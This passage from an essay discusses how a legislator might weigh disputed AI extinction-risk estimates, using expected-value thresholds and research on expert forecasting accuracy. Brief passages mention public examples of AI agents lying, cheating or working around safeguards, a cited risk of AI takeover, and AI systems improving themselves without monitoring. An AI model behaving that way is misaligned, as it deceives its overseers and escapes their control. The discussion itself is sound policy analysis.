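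Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a rule against publishing AI models that anyone can download and modify. Researchers and small companies that rely on such models would lose most. If they ask a legislator why they should accept this loss, "experts say 5%" is a poor answer, because they can name experts who say 0.1%, and neither side can show how it got its figure. Numbers also may not convey how worried someone is. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected an optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower.

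The demand for public reasons seems right, but it also applies to a government that does nothing. If companies are building something that might kill people who never agreed to the risk, those people can ask why the state allows it. Véliz, who strongly doubts the forecasts, complains that the people who bear most of the risk don't make the decisions, and compares AI executives to the bankers of 2008. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That view is common in liberal politics, but it is easier to defend when people endanger only themselves.

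The researcher Ajeya Cotra is far more worried about extinction than Narayanan and Kapoor, but she has more sympathy with their essay than most people who share her fears. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court. Judges exclude rumours, even though a rumour is some evidence, because a court that admitted them would convict too many innocent people. Scientists also insist on strict procedures, such as peer review and repeatable experiments, so that people who start with different opinions can agree on the results. She expects that if governments stopped caring whether policy had a scientific basis, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to pass careful AI laws.

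These standards cause delay. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. Cotra estimates that scientists took about another eighty years to reach a consensus. She fears that with AI, the same caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology changes faster than scientists can study it. Her example comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In a randomised trial, it found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on, because they didn't want to risk doing their usual tasks without AI.

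Arrhenius is a convenient example because we know he was right. A minister in 1896 would have had trouble telling him apart from other scientists with bold theories, and Cotra's comparison can't help the legislator identify which speculative warnings will prove true. But it does show why a standard of proof that is tolerable for one danger can be reckless for another. Governments still had time to act on climate change when the evidence came in.

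Cotra thinks researchers may still reach enough agreement to support serious technical standards in time, so she doesn't conclude that governments should simply act on speculation. Her reason is that researchers now have a great deal to study in AI systems, including thousands of public examples of AI agents that lied, cheated or worked around safeguards. The legislator could cite these examples to voters and companies without mentioning a probability of extinction.

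### Probabilities for events that happen once

Some critics go further and say that it makes no sense to give a probability to an event that can happen only once. Alexander (2024) replies in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people will always need to say how likely such events are, and that words are too imprecise. It's "very unlikely" that humans will reach Pluto by 2050 and "very unlikely" that they will reach another galaxy, but the second is much less likely. He also describes a team of forecasters who give a president a 17% chance of impeachment. He argues that if an oil trader makes more money over the years by using the team's numbers than by using any others, it would be odd to deny that the numbers are probabilities.

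Alexander accepts that people should hold their probabilities about AI more loosely than those about elections. But he thinks a number is still the best way to express a loosely held opinion, and that it was never supposed to show how much evidence someone has. For example, the probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a bent one, if you have no idea which side the bent coin favours.

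He then claims that a person who knew nothing about AI should say 50%. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani reject this in their podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, and I think they are right to, because ignorance alone doesn't determine a number. Such a person would seem to give extinction 50% if the possible outcomes are extinction and survival, but a third if they are extinction, survival under the control of machines and survival in freedom. Alexander's argument doesn't depend much on the claim, since he adds that everyone does know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

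His defence does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they say they largely agree with him about unique events. They argue that existing estimates of the probability of extinction are too poor to justify laws, not that such a probability is meaningless. A political scientist's essay, *We're all going to die?* (2026), similarly doesn't object to the percentages as long as everyone understands that they express personal confidence, unlike the odds in a lottery.

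The two coins also show why a probability on its own isn't enough for a decision. Someone betting on the bent coin should first ask for a few practice tosses, which would be a waste of time with the fair one. The legislator has a similar reason to ask each expert how much their estimate could change with further evidence.

### Doing nothing also assumes a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject policies that would make sense only if the danger were urgent and serious, above all restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also be helpful if it is high.

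The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a related point in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He suspects that people who dismiss the risk either feel sure it's tiny or think we may ignore it even though it isn't, and he finds both positions unreasonable. He argues that if there's even a 1% chance that someone will build a technology within ten years that humanity might not survive, governments should urgently investigate and take some precautions. One commenter objected that nobody can ever refute such a figure, because after ten years without a catastrophe, someone who had said 2% and someone who had said 0.002% could both claim to have been right.

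That is a good reason not to treat the 1% as a finding, but it applies equally to the 0.002%. Suppose a bill would be worth passing if the risk were above 1%. A legislator who votes against it because extinction is too unlikely is acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if she has never thought of a number. The critics also have opinions about the size of the risk. Véliz thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they would choose those if they had to trust any of the figures.

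In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani proposes a way to decide without probabilities. People should suggest possible actions, criticise and improve them for as long as the importance of the decision warrants, and then choose the one that best survives criticism. Good committees work much like this, and the method would expose many bad bills. But sooner or later a critic of an expensive bill will say that the disaster is too unlikely to be worth the money, and the committee will have to decide whether that's true.

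### What the numbers are for

Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, asked in September 2026 what such forecasts are meant to achieve. People use predictions to make small talk, get attention and build a reputation, as well as to make decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He repeats a story about a large computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think hard enough about whether people would get it from the company's mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Harford wonders whether swapping p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI, "or a good way to avoid them."

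It probably depends on the next question. If the legislator hears "10%" and only asks the next witness for another number, she will learn very little. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities can be useful for policy even when the event is unique. One use is to find out what would change an expert's mind. Let *H* be the catastrophe and *E* some earlier event, such as a major cyberattack by AI agents. By the rules of probability:

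*P*(*H* | *E*) ≤ *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*)

An expert who gives catastrophe a 10% chance and the cyberattack an 80% chance can't put catastrophe above 12.5% after the attack happens. A sceptic who gives catastrophe 0.1% and the cyberattack 1% could go as high as 10%. If the legislator asks both about the cyberattack in advance, she'll know which one it should surprise more and how much it should change their forecasts of catastrophe. Harford similarly sees some promise in forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can observe those disasters and perhaps learn something about larger ones.

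### When the experts' disagreement doesn't matter

The legislator doesn't always need to know who is right. Suppose a law would cost *C*. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the law, *r* the fraction of that probability the law would remove, and *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, measured in the same units as *C*. The law is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

which means that *p* has to be higher than *C* / (*r* × *L*).

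Two hypothetical laws each cost 1, and the catastrophe would cost 1,000. A reporting law, requiring companies to disclose dangerous test results, would remove a tenth of the risk. A licensing law would remove half. The reporting law is worthwhile if the risk is above 1 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 1%, and the licensing law if it is above 1 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2%. The table gives the expected benefit of each law for four estimates of the risk, including the median estimates of superforecasters (0.38%) and domain experts (3%) in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

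| Estimate of the risk | Benefit of reporting law (cost 1) | Benefit of licensing law (cost 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.38% | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| 3% | 3 | 15 |
| 10% | 10 | 50 |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 3% will disagree about the reporting law but agree that the licensing law is worth passing. A legislator choosing only whether to license doesn't need to know which of them is right. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (2026) wrote that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies. That's true of both laws here, but it wouldn't be true of a law with a 5% threshold, which a very costly halt to all AI development might have.

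A loss only 1,000 times the cost of the law is low for extinction. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, purely for illustration, *L* is $8,000 trillion, so the law would have to cost $8 trillion for the ratio to be that low. A law that cost $8 billion and removed a tenth of the risk would be worth passing at any risk above 0.001%, which is lower than nearly every expert's estimate. But if it removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the threshold would be back at 1%.

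So the legislator needs to know *r* as well, and people have no better evidence about *r* than about *p*. Another of Chappell's commenters argued that researchers can't make a technology safe before it exists, in which case *r* for safety research is close to zero and even a high *p* wouldn't justify paying for it. Sceptics about the danger may also doubt the remedies. If the expert who says 0.38% thinks licensing would remove only a tenth of the risk, the two experts disagree again.

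People can easily confuse reducing a risk by a fraction of itself with reducing it by a number of percentage points. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a mathematician who isn't sure how worried to be but has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety, reasons that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, because a thousandth of the world's population is a little over eight million. If mathematicians could remove a thousandth of the existing risk, the expected number would be about 820,000 for a risk of 10% and 31,000 for a risk of 0.38%. Gowers's version still depends on p(doom), though it seems to avoid that dispute, because someone who thinks the whole risk is below 0.1%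 can't accept that mathematicians could reduce it by 0.1 percentage points.

### Side effects

The rule so far counts only the effect on extinction. Many laws would do some good even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. If *B* is that other benefit, the law is worthwhile when *B* + *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose the reporting law would also prevent enough fraud and cybercrime to make *B* equal 0.7. Its threshold then falls from 1% to 0.3%, and the person who puts the probability at 0.38% can support it.

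Policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour have a *B* at least as large as *C*, so they make sense even if *p* is zero. In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they say that governments spend far too little on resilience against pandemics and cyberattacks, and that expected-benefit calculations are a good way to show it. They cite a pre-COVID report that estimated adequate pandemic preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person a year, and warned of an outbreak that could wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. That loss would be roughly $550 a person. At $2 a year, preparation would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such an outbreak by about 0.4 percentage points, even ignoring deaths.

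People with opposite forecasts can agree on more than resilience. Kapoor expects AI to spread slowly and remain unreliable at many routine tasks until at least 2029, but he wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) with some of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario. According to the abstract, they all want governments to stop AI systems from controlling critical infrastructure on their own, to make developers more transparent, and to require independent audits. They also don't want any company to let AI systems improve themselves without monitoring. Their agreement is useful evidence for the legislator because each side could have rejected the other's proposals.

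A strict licensing law might also increase the danger by driving AI research into countries with weaker rules. Suppose there's an 80% chance that licensing would halve the risk and a 20% chance that it would double it. The expected value of *r* is then 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, so the person whose estimate is 0.38% should now oppose the law. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions on AI development increase the risk overall, *r* is negative, and a higher *p* makes restrictions worse. To settle that dispute, the legislator would need evidence about how companies and other governments respond to restrictions rather than a better estimate of p(doom).

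### Whether to wait

The rule also omits the legislator's option to commission more research and vote next year. Suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%, an average of 1.55%. If she passes the original reporting law now, the expected benefit is 1.55 and the cost is 1, for a net gain of 0.55. If she waits and the research shows which estimate is right, she'll pass the law only if the risk is 3%. She then gains 2 half the time, or 1 on average, so waiting is better.

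This assumes that nothing is lost during the year. If the delay destroys a fraction *f* of the law's benefit, because some of the danger arrives before the law does, the average gain from waiting is

½ × (3 × (1 − *f*) − 1) = 1 − 1.5*f*

This is lower than 0.55 when *f* is above 30%. The example also overstates the case for waiting, because a year of research is unlikely to settle which estimate is right. If it settles nothing, she has lost a year for no benefit.

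The legislator could also pass a law that is easy to repeal. Suppose that passing it now and repealing it after a year, if the risk turns out to be low, would mean a total loss of 0.2. Her average gain is ½ × 2 − ½ × 0.2 = 0.9, and acting now is better than waiting if the delay would destroy more than about 7% of the benefit. She should therefore want less evidence before passing a temporary reporting rule than before passing a permanent ban. Extinction is the extreme case of an irreversible outcome, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

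How much she would lose by waiting depends on how soon the danger could arrive, which experts also dispute. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #194* that many people had shortened their forecasts after METR reported on how fast AI was speeding up AI research. Paul Christiano now saw a "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thought there was a real danger of passing a point of no return in 2027, but he also thought people had changed their forecasts too much, and he told readers to be prepared for 2029 to look mostly normal. If Christiano is right, waiting a year could forfeit most of the benefit of any law, but if things still look normal in 2029, she would have lost little by spending a year on research.

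### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it's rational to believe in God even if God is very unlikely to exist, because a believer stands to gain eternal happiness and an unbeliever risks eternal hell. Any chance at all, multiplied by an infinite reward, outweighs anything a believer gives up in this life. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in people who count everyone who would never be born because of an AI catastrophe, as well as everyone who would die in it.

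Suppose that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives. A law that removed a thousandth of a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, so governments would have to take almost any story about extinction seriously. An opponent could claim, with just as little evidence, that the same law raises the risk by a thousandth and so loses 10,000 lives. When so many lives are at stake, the decision depends on differences in probability far too small for anyone to estimate.

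Chappell's 1% is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascal-style arguments. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that a 1% risk to the billions of people now alive would justify drastic action, such as stopping AI development. They object to acting on the 1% because it has no method behind it, which is a separate objection from the one about tiny probabilities.

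The legislator can avoid Pascal's wager by ignoring future generations and using an estimate from the low end of what informed people believe. If the risk is 0.1% and each of 8 billion lives is valued at an illustrative $1 million, a law that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth up to $800 billion. The assumption that the law would remove a tenth of the risk may well be the most doubtful part of that calculation.

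## When expertise makes forecasts more accurate

The four kinds of advice rest partly on claims that researchers can test. Deferring to experts makes sense only if their knowledge makes their forecasts more accurate. Choosing experts by their records works only if somebody's record on AI stands out. How far a legislator should act on an unproven warning depends partly on whether similar past warnings deserved more or less attention than they got. The best evidence is on whether knowledge improves accuracy, because psychologists have scored experts' predictions since at least the 1950s.

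Studies of expert judgment seem to contradict each other. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns have recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. But in 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists. In almost every study, the formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour better, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

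### What experts need in order to learn

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) attributed much of the contradiction between findings on expert performance to the tasks studied. Researchers who found experts disappointing had mostly studied predictions about human behaviour, while those who admired experts had studied stable subjects such as physics. In his review, livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others.

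Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in human judgment, while Gary Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They began a joint project expecting to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concludes that experts develop reliable intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain dependable cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

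A burning building usually shows signs before it collapses, and a fire commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. A share trader has no such cues, because the market price already reflects public information. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician in the early twentieth century who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease.

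An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for checking these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could predict how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People tend to feel confident when their evidence is consistent, even if it is thin. A legislator therefore learns little about a forecast's accuracy from how certain an AI researcher sounds.

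Weather forecasters meet both conditions. When they forecast rain for tomorrow, they find out the next day whether they were right, and they do this hundreds of times a year. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, and that accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. Weather forecasters are less successful with hail. A political analyst who predicts whether a regime will last ten years has a much harder job still, because she waits a decade for one result, and by then the circumstances may have changed too much for her to learn from it.

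Where cues are weak, a formula often predicts better than an expert because it applies the cues consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas were more accurate in 63, experts were more accurate in eight, and the rest were roughly ties. But building such a formula requires many similar past cases, which AI catastrophe lacks, so a legislator can't use one to replace the experts on that subject.

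This account is about intuition, but experts can also reason from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they predict eclipses. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such theory. Even for the simpler question of when human-level AI will arrive, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes a lack of resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against.

### Tetlock's political experts

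The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting in politics and published it in 2005. Over nearly two decades, 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living gave him more than 80,000 probability estimates. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

According to Collins's summary of the book *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had doctorates and averaged 12 years of experience, but they barely outperformed someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance. More experience did not make their forecasts more accurate. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, as well as simple rules such as assuming that leaders and policies would change as often as they had before.

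Kahneman and Klein took this to mean that experts do no better than "untrained readers of newspapers" and that long-range political forecasting is "simply impossible". The study doesn't support such strong claims. The experts clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so some knowledge helped. Tetlock also had too few very long-range forecasts at the time to show that they must fail. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later complained in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The original result still suggests that specialists do little better than other well-informed people on such questions, and therefore that a legislator can't rely on job titles.

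The experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than what they had studied. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, and "foxes", who combine several ideas and readily admit exceptions. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, perhaps because knowing more helped them find support for the theory they already held.

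Hedgehogs could reply that they make bold predictions, and that ordinary scoring undervalues an occasional spectacular success. Tetlock tried several scoring adjustments to address complaints like this, and they narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but didn't close it.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) drew on this kind of work to argue that people can learn to forecast even unique geopolitical events more accurately.

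The project tested this by randomly assigning volunteers to different conditions. About an hour of training in probability, including how to use base rates, improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Working in teams helped too. After each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of forecasters superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top group the following year, whereas almost all would have dropped out if they had only been lucky. This is the best evidence that a forecaster's record can identify skill.

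Most superforecasters are generalists, so their success shows that good forecasting habits can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge on questions that resolve within months. A widely repeated claim that they beat intelligence analysts who had access to secret information by 30% comes from a newspaper column, so it deserves less weight than the published results. Almost none of the tournament's questions ran for more than about a year, so it can't show that the same people would forecast well over decades.

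### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Old long-range forecasts rarely help to fill that gap, because forecasters seldom stated them in a form that can be scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast had no probability or margin of error, so it's hard to say whether it succeeded.

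In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. The last of the 25-year forecast periods ended in 2022.

Tetlock and his colleagues scored the answers mainly with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, so the outcome for that question counts as 1. The specialists' average 25-year forecast for North Korea was 72%, which scores (0.72 − 1)² = 0.078. The generalists' average was 52%, which scores (0.52 − 1)² = 0.230. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In their reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues list the average 25-year forecasts for each country, including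 these:

| Country | Declared nuclear power by 2022? | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

Across all the nuclear questions, the specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. On the border questions, the specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, so the specialists had no advantage there.

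The specialists' result depended on distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't, not just on good calibration. Five of the 42 nuclear questions, or 12%, ended with a new declared nuclear power within 25 years. A forecaster who said 12% every time would have been perfectly calibrated over that period but couldn't have told North Korea from Taiwan. If someone picks at random one of the specialists' 25-year forecasts for a country that went nuclear and one for a country that didn't, there is a 97% chance that the first is higher, compared with 89% for generalists. On borders, accuracy by this measure fell from 86% for five-year forecasts to 75% for 25-year ones.

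The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the difference arises because expertise helps most when a subject has regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. It helps less when the causes are obvious, because everyone forecasts well, or when they vary too much from case to case, because nobody does. A country needs certain materials, skills and political motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them, whereas borders move for many unrelated reasons. Another commentator, Etel Solingen, proposed that the generalists relied too much on the theory that threatened states arm themselves. That fits the generalists' higher forecasts for most of the threatened countries that never built a bomb.

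The study is also one of the few direct tests of whether specialists exaggerate the dangers they study. The nuclear specialists did overestimate the risk of proliferation on average, but less than the generalists did. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of proliferating, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. This doesn't show that AI safety researchers also exaggerate less than generalists.

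Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing large conclusions. Only four nuclear specialists took part in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war, and its results show how easily a single event can reverse a good score when the danger is rare. The nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. When a catastrophe can happen at most once, the less worried group has the better score every year until it happens. A legislator may therefore find that AI sceptics have the better score so far even if they underestimate the risk.

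Without waiting for outcomes, the legislator can check whether an expert's forecasts for different periods are consistent. If the yearly risk is *f* and stays constant, the risk over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*T*</sup>, so a 1% yearly risk becomes a 63% risk over a century. Most people adjust too little when the period gets longer. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula, and they were also the most accurate on the nuclear questions. If an AI researcher gives a 2% risk of catastrophe over the next five years, a constant rate would imply 9.6% over the next 25. A researcher who gives 3% instead may have a good reason to expect the yearly risk to fall, but the legislator should ask what it is.

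### Weighting experts by a test

Researchers can test experts instead of waiting decades for a track record. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the best-known method, which he calls the classical model. Organisers first ask experts questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. The results determine how much each expert's opinion counts on the questions that nobody can answer yet. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, which applies the model to the treatment of childbirth injuries, notes that people have also used it in aviation, nuclear safety and climate research.

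In a common version, each expert gives a median and a 90% range for every quantity. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above it. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be these four expected shares, *s<sub>i</sub>* the actual ones and *N* the number of test questions. The mismatch is

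2*N* × Σ *s<sub>i</sub>* ln(*s<sub>i</sub>* / *p<sub>i</sub>*)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because a range that includes every plausible value is useless. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

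In a made-up example with 20 test questions and a cut-off of 0.05, a well-calibrated expert would expect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 44% |
| Ben | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.99 | 56% |
| Carla | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 0.015 | 0% |

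Carla gives the narrowest ranges, but eight of the 20 true values fall outside them, so her opinion gets no weight. Ben is less well calibrated than Ana but gets more weight because his ranges are narrower.

The obvious alternative is to give everyone equal weight. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) compared the two approaches across 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They used 80% of the test questions in each study to set the weights and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

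But the score in that comparison again multiplied calibration by information. Equal weighting was better calibrated, and Cooke's weights scored higher overall because they produced much narrower ranges. For a legislator worried about a disaster outside everyone's expected range, narrower ranges may not be worth the worse calibration.

Other critics doubt that Cooke's weights have an advantage. The decision analyst Robert Clemen (2008) re-examined 14 earlier studies by leaving out one test question at a time, and found that Cooke's weights did better in only nine. Cooke answered that this procedure is biased against his method, because leaving out a question raises the weight of experts who did badly on it. Another, practical worry is that one or two experts can end up with nearly all the weight after only about ten questions.

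The hardest problem in testing how accurately experts forecast AI risk is choosing which of their predictions to check. If an engineer has accurately estimated how often one type of valve fails, that is evidence that her estimates for a similar valve will be accurate too. But AI researchers' accuracy in predicting next year's benchmark results may be only weak evidence of how well they can estimate the risk of extinction.

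### What reputation is worth

Most people who need an expert look for someone senior and well regarded, as Anderson's ranking of credentials recommends, rather than setting a test. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, checked whether this works. In six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, 123 people from fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity rated how well they and the other participants would answer factual questions about their subject, then answered the questions.

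Participants largely agreed about who would do well. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings had correlations of 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most people had only heard each other's one-minute introductions. More experienced people tended to get higher ratings, but these ratings were poor predictors of accuracy. For the final answers, correlations between status and accuracy ranged from 0.47 in the expected direction to 0.12 in the opposite direction, and none was statistically significant.

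These results don't quite show that reputation is worthless. With about 20 people in a workshop, a correlation between status and accuracy has to reach roughly 0.44 to be statistically significant. In five of the six workshops, higher-status participants were at least slightly more accurate in the end. The correlation averaged about 0.18 across all six, so status would account for around 3% of the variation in accuracy. Everyone also had some relevant background, so the study didn't test whether laypeople would have done as well.

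*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later study that used questions about the Great Barrier Reef, found something similar. The age, academic title and employer of its 76 participants made no clear difference to their performance, but those who had published at least one technical report or paper were somewhat better calibrated.

Burgman and colleagues found a more reliable method, in which participants saw each other's estimates, in most cases discussed why they differed, and then privately answered again. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops. The group's average after discussion was about as good as the first answers of its most highly regarded member, or better. Averaging also beat most individual forecasters in the 25-year study, with the largest gains over the longest period.

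### Criteria for trusting a forecast

The legislator can rank the signs of a trustworthy forecast by how well researchers have tested them. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the studies above.

| What to look for | Strength of the evidence | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The subject has regular patterns, and forecasters get prompt feedback | Strong | The same pattern appears across many professions |
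| The forecast averages several people's estimates | Strong | Averages beat most individuals in many settings, though shared errors remain |
| The forecaster has a good record on many similar questions | Strong up to about a year, weak beyond | Superforecasters stayed ahead from year to year, but few people have long-range records |
| The forecaster did well on test questions from the same field | Moderate | Cooke's weights usually won, but not on calibration alone |
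| The forecaster combines several theories and admits exceptions | Moderate | Tetlock found this in a large study, but it was a correlation |
| The forecaster specialises in the subject | Mixed | It helped with nuclear proliferation but not with borders |
| The forecaster's risk estimates fit together over different periods | Weak | One small study |
| The forecaster is senior and well regarded | Weak | Correlations with accuracy were small, and the workshops were too |
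| The forecaster sounds confident | Good evidence that this is a poor guide | People often feel sure in fields where they have no skill |

Apart from averaging, the best-supported criteria work only when the outcomes of forecasts are known. The legislator can therefore apply them to forecasts of how quickly AI improves, many of which were for dates that have already passed, but not to forecasts of extinction.

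## Whether forecasts about AI show whom to trust

Since the 1950s, people have predicted when human-level AI will arrive, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Since 2022, researchers have also asked experts and superforecasters the same questions about AI and scored their answers. The legislator can learn something from both records about who understands AI's progress, and she would also like to learn from them whose p(doom) to believe.

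### Old predictions of human-level AI

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were often 50 years apart. Predictors most often expected it in 15 to 25 years, and 15 of the predictions had already failed. The data didn't support a popular theory that AI researchers choose a date near the end of their own lives, so that the technology arrives in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the person's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the person's expected death.

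Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of journalists and amateurs. This finding, which would count heavily against deferring to experts on timing, rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the dataset had no column for whether someone was an expert. It had a column for how each person had reached their prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala, who agree that they made a mistake, had apparently taken the people with that entry to be the experts. Ray Kurzweil and several others were therefore counted as experts when they gave no reasons for a prediction and as non-experts when they did.

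Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the people actually did:

| Group | Expected human-level AI in 10–25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts differ, though Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. The difference doesn't show who knows more, since people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to make a career of AI.

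AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that when predictions span a century, many must be wrong, but the whole spread can still be informative. Older and newer predictions look alike, which is weak evidence that predictors weren't responding much to new developments. Still, if people always say "in about 20 years", some of them will eventually be right. The failed predictions of the 1970s are a reason to be unsure about dates, but they don't refute someone who made the same prediction in 2010.

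### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

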